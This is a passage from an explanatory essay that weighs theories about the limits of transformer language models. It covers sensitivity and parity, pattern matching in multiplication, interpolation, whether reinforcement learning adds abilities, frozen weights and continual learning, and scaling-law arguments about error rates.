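*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects this number to the shape of the landscape. If an attention head spreads its weight over *n* bits, flipping one of them moves its average by only about 1/*n*, and the network has to turn that difference into the opposite answer. It can do this in its normalisation step, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread and so greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this trick to build a transformer by hand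 that computes parity, but they found that training did not arrive at it.

The trick only works while the spread stays very small. A slight change to the weights makes it larger, and the network stops responding to single bits. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. If the network answers 1 or −1, they prove that, for long inputs,

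*sharpness ≥ as_n(f)/n − a small term*

The fraction is 1 for parity at every length, while for majority it is about 0.08 at 101 bits and shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. A sharpness of 1 means that the altered network is as far from the right answers as one that always outputs 0, halfway between yes and no. Slightly altering a transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore makes it much worse. Widening the network doesn't help, since extra width only reduces the small term.

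Hahn and Rofin also trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the sharpness of the trained networks rose steadily with string length. For majority and two other functions of low sensitivity, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. Some runs did learn parity at these lengths, and Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed. But any small departure from the exact solution makes the answers wrong on long enough strings, which explains why transformers that have learned parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Older recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time and update a running state, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings.

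A transformer can work the same way if it writes down intermediate steps. For the string 1011, it writes the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2, whatever the string's length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a model this way, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent finds such step-by-step solutions, at least for a one-layer transformer on some tracking tasks. How far the solution extends beyond the training length depends on the task. If only one move leads from any given state to any other, as when turning a dial, a model trained on short sequences can handle much longer ones. Following one of five cups through a list of shuffles is harder,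 because 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a cup from a given place to another given place. These similar shuffles dilute the network's attention to the relevant step, so the model can handle lists only up to a fixed multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues overcome this limit by repeatedly training the model on its own answers to longer lists, which doubles the length each time.

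A transformer that has to give the parity of a long string at once must compute a function that is sensitive to every bit, because changing any bit changes the parity. It is nearly established that training can't find such a function. The proof shows that good parameter settings are isolated, but not quite that gradient descent misses them. It also concerns encoders, where each position can use the whole text, whereas a position in an LLM can use only the text up to that point. There is good evidence that this limit causes the failures, since writing out the steps removes the sensitivity and the failures disappear with it. A model with a chain of thought therefore doesn't need to compute the sensitive function, so the limit doesn't carry over to reasoning models.

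### Pattern matching in multiplication

A broader theory is that training gives a transformer fragments of solved problems instead of a method. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Faith and Fate* to explain why language models did badly at tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers.

"Faith and Fate" represents each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and arrows from the results it depends on. In 47 × 36, for instance, the 28 in the first row of working comes from 4 × 6 = 24 plus the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42. The full computation of a point is everything that leads to it. The paper's hypothesis is that a transformer recalls full computations from its training data and strings them together, a process called linearized subgraph matching.

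A model of this kind should get the last digit of a product right and have trouble with the middle digits. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, but the last digit of the product depends only on the two final digits, which can form 100 pairs. The middle digits depend on nearly all the others, so a test problem will seldom match anything in training. To test the hypothesis, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computations behind each test problem had appeared in the training data. These computations had appeared more often for the problems the models got right.

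That correlation is suggestive but doesn't establish what the models had learned. A model with a general but error-prone procedure would also do best on the steps it had seen most often in training. The architecture also doesn't force a transformer to match fragments here, because multiplication is in TC0.

Training on worked steps changes the problem much as it does for parity. If the model writes every intermediate result, each next token takes only a small computation, similar to ones the model has seen many times. Huang and colleagues' model learned a step for tracking the cups that it could repeat beyond the training length. They did not study multiplication, but tracking the cups is probably harder than multiplication for a transformer that answers at once. A model working in short steps also solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without error, although it had help from people and software.

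A defender of the theory could reply that each of those steps still matches a familiar fragment. If that is true, matching fragments is enough for long calculations as long as the model writes down the results, and the theory no longer predicts failure. So the need condition does not hold for models with a chain of thought. For older models that answered without one, the theory remains a plausible explanation that rests on a correlation.

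### Interpolation

Interpolation means predicting a new case from its similarity to known ones. Many sceptics think neural networks can do nothing else, and that an LLM can therefore fill the gaps between its training examples but can't work out a rule the examples don't show. This is hard to test on an LLM because its training data is so large that it may always contain something similar to the test question. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested the claim on a problem small enough to rule out such overlap. The study is small and synthetic, and its single author works at the company Kortical.

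The problem is a cellular automaton, a row of cells containing 0s and 1s that changes at each step according to a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR, or parity, of three bits: its own and those of its two neighbours. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. In training, Gray hid one entry by not scoring any cell where its pattern occurred. The model was never corrected directly on the hidden entry, but it got indirect evidence because it had to predict four rows in succession, and a wrong value in one row leads to errors in scored cells in the next.

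Parity makes similarity misleading. Suppose that the hidden pattern is 110, which has parity 0. Three of the visible patterns (010, 100 and 111) differ from it by one bit, and all have parity 1. Three more (000, 011 and 101) differ by two bits and have parity 0, and the last, 001, differs by three and has parity 1. Let each visible pattern vote for its own answer, with a weight *w*(*d*) that never increases with the distance *d*. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one are

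*−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)*

This can't be positive, because *w*(1) is at least as large as *w*(2). Even if all the votes have equal weight, the wrong answer wins four to three. Gray proves similar results for several standard prediction methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

A transformer with two layers sometimes recovered the hidden entry anyway. Gray counted a run as successful if the model got at least 70 per cent of the hidden cells right:

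| Hidden entries | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One of 8 in the XOR rule | 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| One of 8 in the XOR rule, only the six patterns that had failed in every run | 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| 8 of 32 in a rule for five cells | 50 passes, with the predicted probabilities as input for the next row | 10 of 10 |
| The same | 50 passes, with predictions rounded to 0 or 1 first | 1 of 10 |
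| The same | One row at a time | 0 of 10 |

The figure in Gray's conclusion, 47 successes in 60 runs, covers only six of the eight patterns. Gray did not run the longer training on the other two, which produced all eight of the early successes, so there is no success rate for the whole rule after 220 passes. Training succeeded in all ten runs on four of the six patterns, and in three and four runs out of ten on the remaining two. The best models got every hidden cell right.

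In most of the shorter runs, the model gave the wrong answer that similarity suggests. This fits Hahn and Rofin's finding that transformers trained on part of a random function of ten bits filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. The XOR rule has an average sensitivity of 3, which drops to 2.25 if its hidden entry is wrong.

The last three rows of the table suggest why some runs succeeded. When the predicted probabilities for one row become the input for the next, gradient descent can trace an error in a later row back to the hidden entry that caused it. Rounding the predictions makes this much harder, and with a single row there is no later error to trace. However, Gray ran this comparison on the five-cell rule, and the proof that similarity fails covers only XOR.

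Pretraining an LLM is also closer to predicting one row at a time, since the model is given the correct text up to each token. Gray therefore ran a second experiment with ordinary next-token training, on chains of two operations such as AND followed by a shift. The model trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and was tested on the missing one. Across all 49 choices of missing pair, it averaged 42 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the best similarity method. Its training had included both operations in other pairs, though, so this tests whether it can recombine known parts.

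Defenders of the interpolation claim can answer that the network first builds a new representation of the patterns and then interpolates within it. Gray's own measurements are consistent with this, since a random forest trained on the numbers inside the network's final layer also gets the hidden entry right at least 94 per cent of the time. But if any representation is allowed, every success counts as interpolation and the claim has no predictive value. The claim is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which similarities count.

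The claim that transformers can only interpolate between inputs is a universal claim that they lack an ability, so a single clear exception refutes it. Gray's successful XOR runs provide one. Gray acknowledges that they don't show that LLMs often go beyond interpolation, or that training on text gives LLMs enough indirect evidence to do so. Gray also points out that a model with no fundamental limit may still have a practical one. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that ordinary training seldom leads past interpolation, which this experiment does not contradict.

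### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, the obstacle is that a model learns only from answers it happens to produce. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards*

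If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct answer 99.2 per cent of the time, so the model rarely learns from problems just out of its reach.

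To find out what a model can reach, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem in 5 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls from over 99 per cent to 50 because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

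Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B eventually solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Further training widened the gap on a set of unseen problems:

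| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@*k* at large *k*. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of six hard problems. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a series of tests. But on MATH500, an easier set, all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared ended ahead of the base model at 256 attempts,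 by at most 1.2 points.

The main objection is that these models had too little training. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer, reported solutions to problems that the base model missed even after extensive sampling. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined a later ProRL model and 19 others, comparing each with the model it started from. Yang divides the improvement in pass@1 into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse). Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. For the ProRL model, finishing accounted for the whole gain on physics problems at the token limit used in training. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5 per cent, or about five, still counted as such after Yang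 sampled again or read the solutions.

Yang's definition of reach is strict because it leaves out problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens, even if it would never have solved them. But it is also generous, because a model that fails a problem eight times may solve it on the ninth attempt. All 20 models started from versions that already wrote long chains of thought, so they may have had less to gain from training.

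The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn *ae* into *c* and another *bc* into *a*, so that *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*. On the two hardest levels, the full list of steps was too long for the 256-token limit, and the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, such as going from *bae* to *a* in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits.

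These shortcuts were new, but the string-task problems were hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the base model might have solved them without the shortcuts. Yang would probably classify much of this gain as finishing, so the two results conflict less than their headline claims suggest.

The number of steps in a problem also affects whether an ability looks new after training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it produce longer solutions that the base model did not. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the solution 36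 per cent of the time. Whether this is a new ability or an old one made reliable depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. A language model gives nearly every possible answer some probability, so saying that the base model cannot do a task means little without specifying the number of attempts.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after a short period of training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. A feature can be inactive in a model that could already have used it, so this change does not prove that training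 built something new, although the paper claims it does.

Outside help can get a model past the problem of groups with no correct answer. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@*k* at every *k* they tested. Cai and colleagues needed much less help. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

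The claim that reinforcement learning adds no abilities rests on a real mechanism, and its need condition is sound as far as it goes, since a model can't reinforce a solution that never appears in its samples. The lack condition, that training has no other way to reach such a solution, is well supported for ordinary training on contest mathematics in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't hold for the same networks once a teacher supplies a few solutions, or for tasks where training can assemble a long solution from steps that the model already gets right some of the time. The argument also sets no fixed limit on LLMs as a class, because if the base model is the upper bound, a better base model raises it.

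## Limits of a model whose weights are frozen

The limits on training concern what a model can do when its training ends. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a theory about the years after that. People keep learning throughout their careers, while an LLM's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Byrnes argues that a frozen model can't make up for this by reading and writing more text. Yuan Cao's case against LLMs also depends on fixed weights, but Byrnes explains how they would limit a model.

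Continual learning, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, is the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes has something more demanding in mind. His examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. A deep Q network estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring. After each move it computes

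*error = points received + γ × (best estimate for the next position) − (estimate for this move)*

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. It then adjusts its weights to reduce such errors. Millions of these adjustments take it from random play to expert play, and it finds strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes calls this gaining knowledge, and distinguishes it from keeping track of information. No set of notes, he says, could give a 15-year-old the abilities of a 35-year-old expert.

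### The imitator and the learner

Suppose that a developer records a deep Q network over a million steps as it learns the game Breakout, trains a transformer to predict each next move, and then freezes the transformer. It can now play by making whatever move it predicts. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving over the next 10 million moves, as the deep Q network would. He thinks not, even if all 10 million fit in its context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

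1. The deep Q network improves because each step changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. It has to work out what the deep Q network would have become using only activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes during a forward pass.
3. Its frozen weights would therefore have to contain a working copy of a different learning algorithm and run it for millions of steps.
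4. To find such a copy, training would have to search through possible learning algorithms, which is far too expensive.

Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and a developer who runs the algorithm is no longer imitating it.

He does not object to imitation in principle. Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner, would consider every possible program and discard those that predict the record badly. The deep Q network is one of these programs, so the ideal learner would eventually settle on it and keep improving as the network does. But this learner needs unlimited computing power, whereas training a transformer only searches through settings of one network's weights.

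Byrnes applies the argument to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about. Human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks LLMs with frozen weights would not, because they couldn't build on a field that was missing from their training data, even with its textbook in the context window.

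Byrnes gives the example of an LLM that has never seen any linear algebra. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. Each layer of the network can build only on the layers before it, so a forward pass runs out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors. The next pass starts again with the same weights, and Byrnes regards anything the model has written in the meantime as just more pages of the textbook.

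Byrnes does not claim that LLMs are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether another training loop around an LLM would work. If a program collected the model's work and kept training the model on it, that would count as continual learning by his definition, because the weights would change. He doubts that a closed system of LLMs could teach itself useful new concepts this way, but treats that as a separate question.

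### Learning in the context window

LLMs can learn some things while their weights stay fixed. Given a few examples of a new notation in the prompt, they can often continue it. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) explains how this could work on simple regression tasks, where the model sees pairs of numbers and has to predict the missing half of the last pair. The paper constructs an attention layer that changes the prediction in the same way as one step of gradient descent on the examples, and gives evidence that training finds this construction. Byrnes accepts the result, and thinks frozen LLMs might match what people can learn in a minute, since people learn little in that time.

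A layer may do more than one step's worth of learning, though. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Suppose gradient descent halves the error with each step and a second-order method squares it. Starting from an error of 0.5, gradient descent takes 26 steps to get below one hundred-millionth, while the second-order method takes five.

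A model can sometimes find the result of a learning algorithm without carrying out every update. For linear regression, a formula gives the final answer directly. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a deep Q network, so a model would plausibly have to carry out every update, but Byrnes has not proved this.

Byrnes accepts that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought could in principle simulate a deep Q network and its updates, but he considers this unrealistic, and a rough calculation supports his view. If the network has a million weights and the transformer writes one token for each new value, a million updates take a trillion tokens. Generating them at 100 tokens a second would take more than 300 years.

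A model learning a new field can write definitions, examples and solved problems instead of writing out weights. Byrnes's critics point out that a chain of thought also gets around the fixed number of layers. Byrnes replies that the model still has to understand these notes with the same weights on each pass.

Byrnes's eigenvector example doesn't quite support his argument here. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. To check that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a model can write that 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, and then that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1). Each line takes only a little arithmetic. Byrnes would presumably say that this is following a recipe, and that a mathematician also has to see when an eigenvector would be useful. It may be impossible to break that insight into steps that each fit in one forward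 pass, but the argument about layers doesn't prove it.

### Copying a way of learning

Algorithm distillation directly attempts what Byrnes says cannot work. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning algorithms on many small tasks and saved each run's full history, from the first poor moves to success. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history covering several attempts, froze its weights, and gave it new tasks.

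In one task, an agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and the transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. It still improved from one attempt to the next and reached nearly optimal scores on mostly unseen combinations. It needed less experience than the algorithms it had copied, though those algorithms reached slightly higher final scores.

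The transformer may have learned how to search rooms like these instead of how to learn. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* suggests that it may just copy an earlier run that went well. In it, Byrnes compares such results with a person who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then needs only two. He proposes stopping the recording of the source algorithm before it finds its best strategy and checking whether the transformer gets past that point. Laskin and colleagues recorded each algorithm until it had converged, so their results don't show whether it can.

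Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence, and it refutes the broad claim that imitation can't pass on a way of learning. The source algorithm chose between ten slot machines, favouring those that had paid well or that it had rarely tried. In training, 95 per cent of the time, the odd-numbered machines were more likely to pay out, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. The frozen transformer still did nearly as well as the source algorithm. But the source algorithm ran for only 100 trials and had to remember just a count and an average for each machine, 20 numbers in all, whereas a deep Q network changes hundreds of thousands of weights over millions of steps.

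Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator would do. If *x* is the history so far, *a* the next action and *M* a task, the probability that it chooses *a* is

*P(a | x) = sum over all M of P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)*

They interpret this to mean that the model works out which task it faces and then acts as the source algorithm would in that task. This would support Byrnes, because such a model would fail at a kind of task missing from its training. But the interpretation doesn't hold when the model has the complete history, because by their own definition the source algorithm chooses its action from the history alone. *P(a | x, M)* is then the same for every task, and the formula reduces to the source algorithm itself. A perfect imitator would therefore be a real learner, like Byrnes's ideal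 one. In practice, developers cut off the older history to save computation, and guessing the task then helps.

Ma and colleagues therefore add a second transformer that compresses old experience into a memory of fixed size. They trained the system on slot-machine tasks with an interruption of 50 irrelevant steps, and it also worked with interruptions of 200. An ordinary transformer with a long context did much worse on the longer interruptions. They report that the source algorithm's poor play held the system back in the key-and-door task, as Byrnes would expect. He makes a similar complaint about *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a network design better suited to long histories. None of the four learning curves he examined shows the student doing better than the teaching in its context.

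### Notes, adapters and changing weights

Developers mostly deal with frozen weights by giving the model notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how a harness can save summaries of earlier work and put the relevant ones back into the context window. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, expects scaling such systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

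Byrnes answers by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who has a database of modern textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before he could use any of the material. The comparison is a little unfair, since an LLM already knows a lot of science and most new fields borrow from old ones. But it shows that the hard case is a field that borrows very little. If a model succeeded in such a field by using notes, that would refute the theory, because notes leave the weights frozen.

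Other methods put new information into the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the corrected table might be *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. The correction has 65,536 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. Developers usually train these numbers. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (February 2026), a hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) instead reads a document and generates them at once.

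*Internalizer* (October 2026) does the same for a model with 284 billion parameters and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the correction, and without the document in its context, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 points more often than without the correction. The model was given the correct text before each token, so this tests heavily prompted recall. If its errors were independent, it would recite a 20-token sentence perfectly only about 4 per cent of the time. The paper presents the system as a basis for further work and leaves tests on real tasks for later.

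These methods change the weights, so they can't be counterexamples to a claim about frozen models. Byrnes's argument may also apply to them, because the hypernetwork is itself frozen and has to interpret an unfamiliar document in one pass. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as continual learning in his sense.

Titans and Hope, two designs from Google researchers, depart further from the frozen model. Titans has a memory network that adjusts its weights during use, especially when the input is surprising. In Hope, different parts of the network change at different speeds. One test had models learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. A model that learned only in its context lost the first language when it was taught the second, while a version of Hope with three levels of memory did almost as well as if it had learned only one. The largest Hope model trained from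 scratch had just 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably only makes the model "forget a little bit less".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has often written about this problem, says in *Thoughts on Sutton* that he wouldn't be surprised if some future way of fine-tuning a model during use replicated continual learning. If that happens, Byrnes's theory could be true but matter little, because developers would stop freezing their models' weights.

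### What exactly is missing

It isn't obvious what X is in this theory. If X is lasting changes to the weights, Byrnes has to show that the task requires them, and the slot-machine experiment shows that some learning doesn't require them. If X is the ability to build new concepts on other new concepts, extending an unfamiliar field surely requires it, but it's an open question whether frozen models lack it.

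Byrnes uses the argument about layers to infer missing concepts from frozen weights. The argument is fairly convincing for a model that answers at once, but much less so for one that uses a chain of thought. That leaves the claim that training is unlikely to produce a frozen model that can teach itself a field through its own notes. This is plausible because books rarely record every step that led their authors to understand something. But reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for taking useful notes. Byrnes extends his claim to models trained this way, and in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* he argues that imitation still supplies most of their ability.

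Byrnes points out that LLMs do worse on unusual private codebases, whose many connected parts resemble nothing on the internet. There is little evidence about whether frozen weights are the cause. The model may instead have trouble finding the right passage in a long context, or may lack information that the company's programmers have. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on the codebase and give another copy the same material in its context. If only the fine-tuned copy did well, that would be evidence for Byrnes's view that frozen weights are the cause.

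### An experiment to decide it

Byrnes predicts that an LLM trained without linear algebra would fail to build on the subject when given textbooks about it, and says that nobody has run the experiment. Running it would be awkward, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer science. Inventing a field would be easier. A program could generate a mathematical system with twelve levels of definitions, each using the levels below, and mathematicians could check that the system isn't a known field under other names.

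The frozen model would get a textbook in its context window, a long chain of thought and up to 100 million tokens of its own notes, which it could search and revise over ten study periods. A second copy would get the same materials and total compute, but also train on the textbook and its own solutions after each period. A third copy, trained beforehand on many texts about the field, would show whether a model of this size can solve the problems at all. A fourth would take the test without the textbook, to show how much a model can guess.

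After each study period, the models would face 1,000 new problems at every level, including theorems that the textbook doesn't mention, and a program would check the proofs. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, complains that tests measure how smart AI agents are rather than how much they learn. In this test, improvement from one period to the next would matter as much as the final score.

If Byrnes is right, the frozen model will manage the lower levels and then stall, however long it studies. His critics would expect it to keep advancing, perhaps slowly. A reasonable threshold for success is 90 per cent of the third copy's score at the top three levels.

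| Frozen model | Copy that keeps training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the threshold | Any result | The theory is false for this field |
| Stalls | Reaches the threshold | Strong evidence that frozen weights are the obstacle for this model |
| Stalls | Stalls | Little, since the training method or the textbook may be at fault |

Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with larger models, to see whether the level at which they stall keeps rising.

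## Limits read from scaling curves and error rates

A model could have every ability that the earlier theories rule out and still make too many mistakes to be useful. Some sceptics therefore argue from error rates that some mistakes will remain however much developers spend and whatever the network can represent or learn.

### How slowly the curve falls

While a language model trains, its developers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In bits, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. When developers train a series of similar models with more and more compute, the average loss on new text falls along a smooth curve, roughly

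*L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a*

Here *C* is the training compute (elsewhere it is the class of models), and *L*(*C*) is the average loss of a model trained with that much compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable. If a book records a series of coin tosses, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on each toss. *C₀* is the compute at which the rest of the loss, the reducible part, equals 1, and the exponent *a* sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

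To halve the reducible part, a developer has to multiply the compute by 2^(1/*a*). To cut it to a tenth, the factor is 10^(1/*a*):

| Exponent *a* | Extra compute to halve the reducible part | Extra compute to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 10^20 times |

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, base their argument on scaling exponents. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 0.5, and scientists already consider that slow. For language models, Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as a generous figure and 0.05 as the figure for compute, based on measurements OpenAI published in 2020. They conclude that making LLMs reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

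Their version of the law has no *E* term, so taken literally, it predicts that a large enough model would have no error. Their argument can therefore only be about how large a model people can afford, and the resource limit R in the full incapacity claim has to be a budget.

Leaving out *E* also makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the loss is 3 bits, of which 1.8 are irreducible, so the reducible part is 40 per cent of the total. If the total is falling as if the exponent were 0.05, the reducible part must be falling with an exponent of 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. Halving the reducible part then takes 256 times the compute instead of a million times. These values are invented, but the direction of the error is the same for any *E* above zero.

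Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. A transformer that turned bell-shaped inputs into bell-shaped outputs could learn very little, so a useful one produces distributions with fatter tails, in which extreme values are more common. Estimating such a distribution to a given accuracy takes far more data. They present this as a likely mechanism, but they don't derive a specific exponent from it, such as 0.1 rather than 0.3.

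Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to derive the exponents. He starts from a version of the law that separates the number of parameters *N* from the number of training tokens *D*, known as the Chinchilla law:

*L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E*

Enlarging only the network does not change the data term. Majumdar replaces the sum of the network and data terms with the larger of the two, so that the loss depends on whichever resource is scarcer, and he calculates the exponents from how tokens depend on each other across the training tasks. But he assumes that these dependencies themselves follow power laws, which is much of what a derivation would have to explain.

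### From loss to success at a task

Coveney and Succi admit that loss is not the same as error. A model that gives a high probability to "big" when the text has "large" has a higher loss, though nobody would call "big" a mistake. They also note that pushing the loss too low can make a model's output worse.

A large gain on a task can correspond to a tiny fall in the average loss. Suppose a kind of proof has 100 crucial tokens. A model that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will complete 0.6 per cent of such proofs, and a model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time will complete 37 per cent. If such tokens make up 1 per cent of the tokens in the test text, improving from 95 to 99 per cent on them lowers the average loss by only 0.0006 bits.

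A fall in loss can also add very little ability. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* agreed with optimists that a model with the lowest possible loss would have a large share of human abilities, but doubted that they would appear early enough in the fall to matter. A noticeably smarter model might need ten times the compute or 10^100 times, and the most valuable abilities might all appear only when the loss is almost down to *E*.

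At the time, it was hard to tell how much scaling had improved models. When GPT-3 got a few worked examples in its prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts had hidden much of GPT-3's ability, as nost saw it, or the extra size had added little. Larger models are also better at guessing which task a prompt is meant to specify, so a rising score can reflect better guessing as well as more skill. The post argued that abilities nearly always improve gradually. A later note to it cites early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where two example tasks improved smoothly and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The author no longer endorses everything in the post, but uncertainty about when abilities will appear weakens pessimistic predictions too. Coveney and Succi calculate the resources needed to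 lower a model's loss, but not those needed to reach a given test score.

Developers can also reduce errors without more training, for example by having a model answer a question several times and taking the majority answer. If a model is correct 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. This cuts errors more than fortyfold while using five times the compute to answer. Real errors are rarely independent, so the actual gain is smaller, but it doesn't follow the training curve.

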